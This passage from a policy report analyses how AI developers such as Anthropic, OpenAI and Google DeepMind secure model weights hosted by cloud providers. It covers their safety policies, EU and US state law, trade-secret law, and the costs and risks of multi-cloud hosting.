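Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge acceptable to both sides would prefer his interpretation. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, though he wasn't confident either. He pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was outside the scope of ASL-3. They did not agree on whether Anthropic had met its commitment, and no independent reviewer has publicly settled the question.

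Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception to the policy for the major cloud companies. Failing that, he suggested replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push to clarify or revise the policy in its next version.

### Version 3 of the policy

The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the disputed text. It has no list of attackers that Anthropic must stop, no definition of a sophisticated insider and no clause about partners' environments.

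Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, it plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, so the security controls it required of cloud partners in 2025 should continue in some form. But readers can no longer compare those controls with a published list of attackers, so an argument like Habryka's would be much harder to make.

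The industry recommendations become stricter as models become more capable. For models that could help skilled teams create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level. RAND bars third parties from any access to the weights at that level, which would rule out Bedrock in its present form. Anthropic says only that this level is likely to be necessary, and for its own models of this kind it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse.

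For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the recommendations include protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access. They mention employees, contractors and even the developer's chief executive. This reverses the 2025 exception for the most capable models, though again only as a recommendation. A cloud company might count as a contractor, but the policy doesn't say so.

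The same part of the policy contains something close to the exception Habryka had asked for. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet this recommendation without protecting Claude's weights from the three companies that host it.

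That makes sense if the only aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a stolen copy of Claude would be less dangerous at a company with equally strict safeguards than with a criminal group. But it would not protect Anthropic's commercial interests, because Google could follow every safety rule and still use what it learned from Claude to improve Gemini.

Anthropic now reports on its security in Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which describe its protections and how well they work. It may remove details to meet contractual obligations to other companies or to protect information about organisations it works with, so the published reports may well leave out its arrangements with cloud hosts.

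An outside reviewer could see more of this information. Anthropic must arrange such a review when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. According to Anthropic's record of its policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. A separate third-party review, done about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its security worked.

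Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must now review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This gives the officer a clear duty to consider hosts before Anthropic signs a deal. However, the policy has so few specific security requirements left that only a quite bad contract would be inconsistent with it.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, but its summaries of those changes don't mention cloud hosts or insiders. In July, Anthropic said that suppliers hosting its data or infrastructure had to accept extra contract terms, which require a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. Large cloud companies already do these things for other customers, so the terms probably affect smaller hosts more.

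### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition has two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

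In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for its cyber capabilities. It also announced that customers could use Astra through Azure and Bedrock, and Google Cloud began a private preview in October. These cloud providers usually run OpenAI's models themselves.

The framework describes general security controls, such as layers of defence, limited access and independent audits. OpenAI can apply these directly to its own staff and systems. On Bedrock, it has to obtain equivalent protection through its contract with AWS. The contract is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether AWS has to meet the Critical standard or only its own ordinary security rules.

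Suppose OpenAI requires two of its own employees to approve any access to Astra's weights. A dishonest OpenAI engineer would then need an accomplice. The copy at Bedrock would lack this protection unless AWS had a similar rule.

Microsoft's position is different because it has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. If one of its engineers studies Astra's weights for a purpose the licence allows, that isn't theft, and a security policy aimed at unauthorised access wouldn't prevent it. To restrict such work, OpenAI would need a limit in the licence. The "safety guardrails" in the 2025 agreement might include one, but OpenAI didn't explain them.

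Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, links its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's security levels. The September 2025 edition recommends the second level for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and the third or fourth level for models that could speed up or automate AI research. A developer could meet the second level for a model that helps with cyberattacks and still be exposed to dishonest employees.

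Google runs most of its models in its own data centres, where the staff are Google's employees, so the dispute over the word "insider" hardly arises. It would arise if Google put Gemini on the machines it is renting from SpaceX, or when a customer runs Gemini on the customer's premises.

| Developer's policy | Security commitment | How it bears on a host's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection against a published list of attackers | Disputed |
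| Anthropic, since February 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better | No published rule on which staff count as insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Controls that match the model's capability level | Depends on confidential contracts |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended RAND levels | Dishonest staff become a main concern only from the third level |

### The European Union's rules

All of these policies are voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed.

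The reference to physical infrastructure makes it hard for a developer to argue that someone else is responsible for securing a rented data centre. The duty began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

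Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must list the attackers their security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They can still choose how capable an insider to plan for, so the code wouldn't necessarily have settled the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky.

Several of the code's more specific measures apply to weights on a host's machines:

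- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored.
- Only people who need to enter a data centre may do so, and someone regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people or devices.
- The developer runs background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights or to the systems that control access.

A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. For example, Anthropic can't easily run background checks on AWS technicians, but it could require AWS to run them and provide evidence. The register would be useful even without such evidence. Anthropic would have to know about every copy that AWS made on Bedrock, or account for the copies another way.

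Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, as have OpenAI and Anthropic. But the cloud companies signed as providers of their own models. When Amazon hosts Claude, Anthropic is still the provider, so Amazon's signature doesn't by itself commit it to protecting Claude's weights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

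That phrase avoids the problem in Anthropic's policy. An AWS technician must be either an internal or an external party, so the framework has to address theft by that person. The word "unreleased" is less clear, but it presumably refers to weights the developer hasn't published, which would include Claude's. If it meant only the weights of models not yet on sale, the requirement wouldn't cover most of the copies at cloud hosts.

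SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing fairly weak protections against its host's staff and then following that description. But a developer takes a legal risk if it promises more than it delivers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about the developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

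In December 2025, Anthropic published its framework under SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the framework covers the protection of weights. A dispute over its wording could end up in court, whereas the dispute over the 2025 policy took place in the comments under a blog post.

California's reporting rules are narrow. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee of a cloud company sold Claude's weights to a competitor and nobody was hurt, Anthropic wouldn't have to report the theft under this rule. A company following the EU code would have to report it within five days of finding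 out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the legislature did so in 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
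|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Duty on weights | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Similar to California's |
| Time to report an incident | 5 days for stolen weights, under the code | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | 72 hours |
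| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Google could have duties under these laws both as a developer and as a customer of other hosts, but its framework has to cover only its own models, so it doesn't have to publish how it stops its engineers from copying Claude. Anthropic is therefore responsible for describing the security of machines that it doesn't control and may not be able to inspect.

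### The law that applies to the thief

US trade-secret law applies directly to a cloud company and its employees. Anyone who knowingly steals a trade secret for commercial gain can go to prison for up to ten years, or fifteen if they do it to benefit a foreign government. Linwei Ding's conviction for taking Google's files shows that prosecutors use these laws in AI cases.

A company convicted of commercial theft of a trade secret can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If a stolen model saved a cloud company $1 billion in training and research, the maximum fine would be at least $3 billion. The developer that lost the weights could owe far less under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework.

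Trade-secret law protects the weights only if the developer has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Encryption, limits on access and a contract that forbids copying would probably be enough, even if a determined host could get past them. To enforce its rights, the developer would also have to discover the theft and prove who was responsible. On Bedrock, much of the evidence would be in logs that AWS keeps.

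## When are the gains from several clouds worth the added exposure?

Anthropic and OpenAI have gained customers by selling through more clouds and obtained more chips by renting from more clouds. They can often get these benefits through resale or developer-operated hosting, without letting another company run their models. The case for letting another company run them is strongest when valuable customers won't accept any other arrangement.

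### Five ways to host a model

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each arrangement works, and a particular contract could change them. "Outside companies" means companies other than the developer.

| Choice | Outside companies with physical access | Outside companies that administer the model | Customer reach | Bargaining power | Computing supply | If a cloud fails or a partnership ends |
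|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centres | None, or the firms that run the buildings | None | Low, unless clouds resell the service | High with clouds, low with chip makers | Slow to expand | No cloud to lose, but few places to move work |
| One cloud | One | One, or none if the developer runs the model | Medium | Low | Limited to one company's capacity | Poor |
| Several clouds, provider-operated | Several | Several | Highest | Medium | High | Good, though customers may have to rewrite software to switch |
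| Several clouds, developer-operated | Several | None, if the providers' controls work | High | Medium | High | Good, but one fault in the developer's software could affect every cloud |
| Several clouds, strongest models held back | Several for older models, few for the strongest | Depends on who runs each model | High for older models, low for the strongest | Medium | Lower for the strongest models | Poor for the strongest models |

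Switching from provider-operated to developer-operated hosting removes outside administrators with relatively little loss of reach, but it doesn't reduce the number of companies with physical access to the machines.

### How many customers do extra clouds bring?

Amazon and Google brought in 32% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Business Standard. The clouds' share rose only to 48% in the first half of 2026, even though Microsoft was also selling Claude by then. The clouds were still selling far more Claude than a year earlier, but Anthropic's direct sales were growing almost as fast.

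OpenAI sold its best models through only one large cloud until April 2026. That month its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Many of those enterprises, she wrote, were on Amazon Bedrock. She called demand through Amazon "frankly staggering", but she was promoting a new partner, so her account isn't neutral. In December, OpenAI (2026) claimed that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. But they had started from zero less than six months earlier, which makes fast growth easier, and the claim doesn't separate new customers from those who had moved from Azure.

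According to Amazon, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that customers want inference to run near their other applications and data. If he is right, some customers would reject a service that sends their requests outside AWS's systems, and a developer would need to put a copy of its model on Bedrock to win them.

AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* recommends Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, as the default for startups that already use AWS. It suggests Bedrock for startups that have regulatory requirements, need AWS to control their data, or want to combine models from several developers. Both services charge the same price per token. Anthropic can therefore reach many AWS customers without Amazon running Claude for them. Regulated companies are harder to win this way because they would have to rely on Anthropic's own security certification instead of AWS's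 approvals.

Adding clouds helps a developer's sales more than its bargaining power. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's view that customers want competing models and the ability to switch between them. Customers can easily add Claude from a cloud's catalogue, but they can also easily replace it with GPT-6. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms. Anthropic warns investors that this could affect how much computing power those companies give it and how hard they try to sell its models.

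### Computing supply and outages

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has complained about Microsoft's ability to meet the company's computing needs, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. Adding suppliers helped OpenAI get more chips, but some will take years to arrive. Its February 2026 agreement with Amazon, for example, includes Trainium4 chips, which Amazon expected to begin delivering in 2027. In that agreement, the two companies also promised to develop customised models for Amazon's own applications. A deal for more computing power can also bring a host closer to the developer's technology.

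A shortage further up the supply chain would affect every cloud. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic says TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the world's most advanced chips, has at times been unable to meet demand. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a developer can't avoid this problem by changing clouds or building its own data centres.

Using several clouds protects a developer from an outage only if the remaining clouds have spare capacity. Suppose a developer has three clouds that can each handle 100 requests a second, and each is handling 90. If one fails, the other two can take 20 of its 90 requests, and the remaining 70, about a quarter of the developer's total traffic, fail. To avoid losing any requests, the developer would have to leave a third of its machines idle in normal times, which is hard to justify when it is already short of chips.

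A backup service operated by the cloud provider gives better protection against outages than a second service operated by Anthropic. AWS says that Claude Platform on AWS runs on the same inference system as Anthropic's own API, so a fault in that system could stop both. Bedrock, which AWS operates, is separate and might keep working, but it uses a different request format, so a customer would need to adapt its software in advance. Switching between the two Anthropic-operated services is much easier.

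A government order can take a model off every cloud at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, including its foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers could fall back on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

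*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July. Customers had lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and having three clouds hadn't helped.

Partnerships can also break down. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. OpenAI still depended heavily on Azure at the time. Losing a partner could also interrupt payments to Anthropic, because the cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million its customers owed at the end of 2025.

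### When developers hold models back

Developers have delayed or restricted models on partner clouds for several reasons, but in the cases below, none publicly cited distrust of the host.

| Model | Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models | Not on Bedrock until 28 April 2026 | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers had to accept 30 days of data retention | To detect complex attacks |
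| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disabled for all customers in June 2026 | US government order |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Available only through trusted access programmes | Fewer safeguards, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber | Available on Bedrock only to eligible customers | Specialised hacking abilities |

Restricting who can use a model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of companies that hold its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. All three large clouds sell Fable 5.1. A cloud company that hosts it may therefore hold essentially the same weights as Mythos 5.1, even if few of its customers can use Mythos. AWS offers GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock to approved customers (Amazon, 2026), so it has to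 run the model even though most of its customers can't use it.

To protect the weights from a host, the developer has to keep them off the host's machines. The closest example is Azure, whose machines don't hold the Fable and Mythos models, though that probably reflects a gradual rollout.

A developer can also lose customers by imposing restrictions. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that Anthropic acknowledged its retention rule could "pose real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors didn't adopt it. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Zvi considered this slow for the company and mentioned the retention rule as one cause, along with a strong new model from OpenAI and several Claude models that customers disliked. The revenue figures don't show how much the rule contributed.

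In late November Anthropic began to roll out the customer-controlled storage planned under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the data for about 15 minutes at a time. If it detects a possible attack, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the conversations. More than 100 customers helped develop this system, which should let Anthropic offer its strongest models to more cautious companies. The system protects customers' data, but it doesn't keep the weights from the cloud provider.

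### Does a large cloud guard weights better than a young developer?

A company like Amazon has guarded data centres and fought off hackers for many years, while a developer may be only a few years old. RAND agrees that established clouds help protect the organisations that use them. This is a good reason for a young developer to rent from a well-run provider, at least if it is mainly worried about outside attackers.

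A cloud provider's security expertise is a weaker reason to trust it if it sells competing models. Its guards and security engineers answer to its management, so they offer little protection if management wants the weights. Suppose a developer's own data centre has a 3% yearly risk of theft by outsiders and a cloud has a 1% risk. The cloud is safer only if the yearly chance that the provider itself takes the weights is below about 2%. Confidential computing could lower that chance, but current versions have known weaknesses against someone with physical access.

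The argument also supports choosing one good provider more than choosing three, because Google's security doesn't protect the copy at Amazon, and neither company's security protects the developer's own copy.

One option is to host a model in the safest part of a cloud. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, RAND's example of a network suitable for SL3. Keeping every copy of a model in places like this would protect them better than ordinary cloud regions do. But Fable 5.1 is also sold in ordinary clouds, so the GovCloud copy adds to the copies there instead of replacing them.

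### More regions put copies under more governments

A government can use its courts, police or intelligence services to gain access to machines on its territory. It may also have power over a copy of a model's weights stored abroad if the company that holds the copy is based in its country. American law, for instance, can require US cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. Both German and American authorities could therefore gain access to a copy of Claude in an AWS data centre in Germany.

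Customers' legal duties can push developers to accept the added exposure. A bank that must process its data in India needs a model running there, which puts a copy of the weights under Indian jurisdiction. AWS charges Bedrock customers 10% more for a guarantee about where their requests go, which suggests that some are willing to pay for it. The developer could limit its exposure by offering only older models in countries it trusts less.

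The Commerce Department's June order treated giving someone access to a model as an export, which Mondaq describes as a new legal position, and it covered foreign nationals inside the United States. If the department issued a similar order about weights, a developer might have to know the nationality of everyone at its cloud providers who could read the weights, which would be easier with one provider than with four.

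In 2023, OpenAI shared its weights only with Microsoft, but it has since put models on Google's and Amazon's machines. The EU's code of practice has a register of locations but doesn't specify which countries developers should avoid.

### Could weak security slow down a race?

In the online argument about Anthropic's hosts, one commenter gave an unusual defence of weak security, suggesting that companies might hesitate to spend $100 billion on training a model if competitors could steal it. Weak security would make the most expensive models less profitable and could slow the race to build them.

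The effect depends on how likely theft is and how much income it would destroy:

expected income = income without theft × (1 − chance of theft × share of income lost)

Suppose a model costs $100 billion to develop and would earn $130 billion if nobody stole it, and a theft would halve that income. With a 40% chance of theft, the expected income is 130 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or $104 billion, so the developer can still expect a profit. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected income falls to $91 billion and the developer can expect a loss.

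The same reply called weak security a "poor man's auditing agreement" because, if a company built a dangerous model in secret, a government could steal the weights, test them and intervene in time. The reply said this was a terrible way to inspect AI companies, but that anything better was unlikely to come soon. A better method has since begun to appear. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could examine a model without anyone else getting a copy.

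The main objection to relying on theft is that the thieves may be the least careful users, since a developer that weakens its security can't choose who steals the model. Amazon or Google could run a stolen Claude with its own safeguards, but a criminal group might remove every safeguard and use the model for hacking.

Theft could also speed up the race. A developer with a six-month lead can spend some of that time on safety tests. If a rival steals its model, the lead disappears, and the developer may feel pressure to release the next one sooner.

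So far, the risk of theft doesn't seem to have discouraged investment. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments passed $417 billion in early 2026, shortly after it added Microsoft as a third large cloud partner. The companies may think theft is unlikely, or they may expect each model to become outdated before a thief can profit much from it. In either case, security would have to be much worse before they slowed their investment, and by then even criminals could probably steal the weights.

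### From one cloud to three

Suppose a developer offers its model through Cloud A, which runs inference itself. The developer then adds Clouds B and C on the same terms, and later takes over running the model on B and C. The figures in this example are invented, and it leaves out the machines the developer uses for training.

| | Cloud A only | Three provider-operated clouds | A unchanged, B and C developer-operated |
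|---|---|---|---|
| Outside companies with physical access | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Outside companies that administer the model | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clouds where the developer can update the model itself | None | None | B and C |
| Clouds where the developer can look for misuse directly | None | None | B and C |
| Yearly sales | $10 billion | $15 billion | $14.4 billion |

At the first step, B and C add $5 billion in sales. The clouds keep 16% of that, or $0.8 billion, and serving the new customers costs $2.5 billion, which leaves a profit of $1.7 billion. But two more companies then hold the weights and can learn how the model works. The developer also has to deliver each security fix to three companies and wait for all of them to install it.

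If the two new hosts add two percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, and a theft would cost the developer $50 billion, the expected loss is:

2% × $50 billion = $1 billion a year

The step is worth taking for the developer because the extra profit is larger than the expected loss. It would not be if a theft cost more than $85 billion.

At the second step, staff at B and C no longer help run the model, though they can still reach the hardware. The developer can release new features there immediately and compare suspicious requests across both clouds. But some customers leave because they want the cloud company to be the only one that handles their data. This costs the developer $0.6 billion in sales and about $0.2 billion in profit. The change is worthwhile on security grounds alone only if it reduces the yearly risk of theft by at least 0.4 percentage points.

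It might not achieve that. An intruder who takes over one of the developer's administrator accounts could now reach the copies on both B and C. The two providers also have to delete the copies they were running before, and the developer may have no way to check this. Their engineers will still know whatever they have already learned about the model.

Keeping Cloud A provider-operated helps in an outage. If a faulty update stops the model on B and C, A can keep running the previous version, and customers who have prepared for this can switch to A.

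The $50 billion covers only the developer's own losses. Suppose a theft would also cause $100 billion of damage to other people, for example because criminals used the model to attack hospitals and banks. The expected loss from adding B and C would then be 2% of $150 billion, or $3 billion a year, more than the $1.7 billion of extra profit. The developer would still gain from adding the two clouds, because other people would bear $2 billion of that expected loss.
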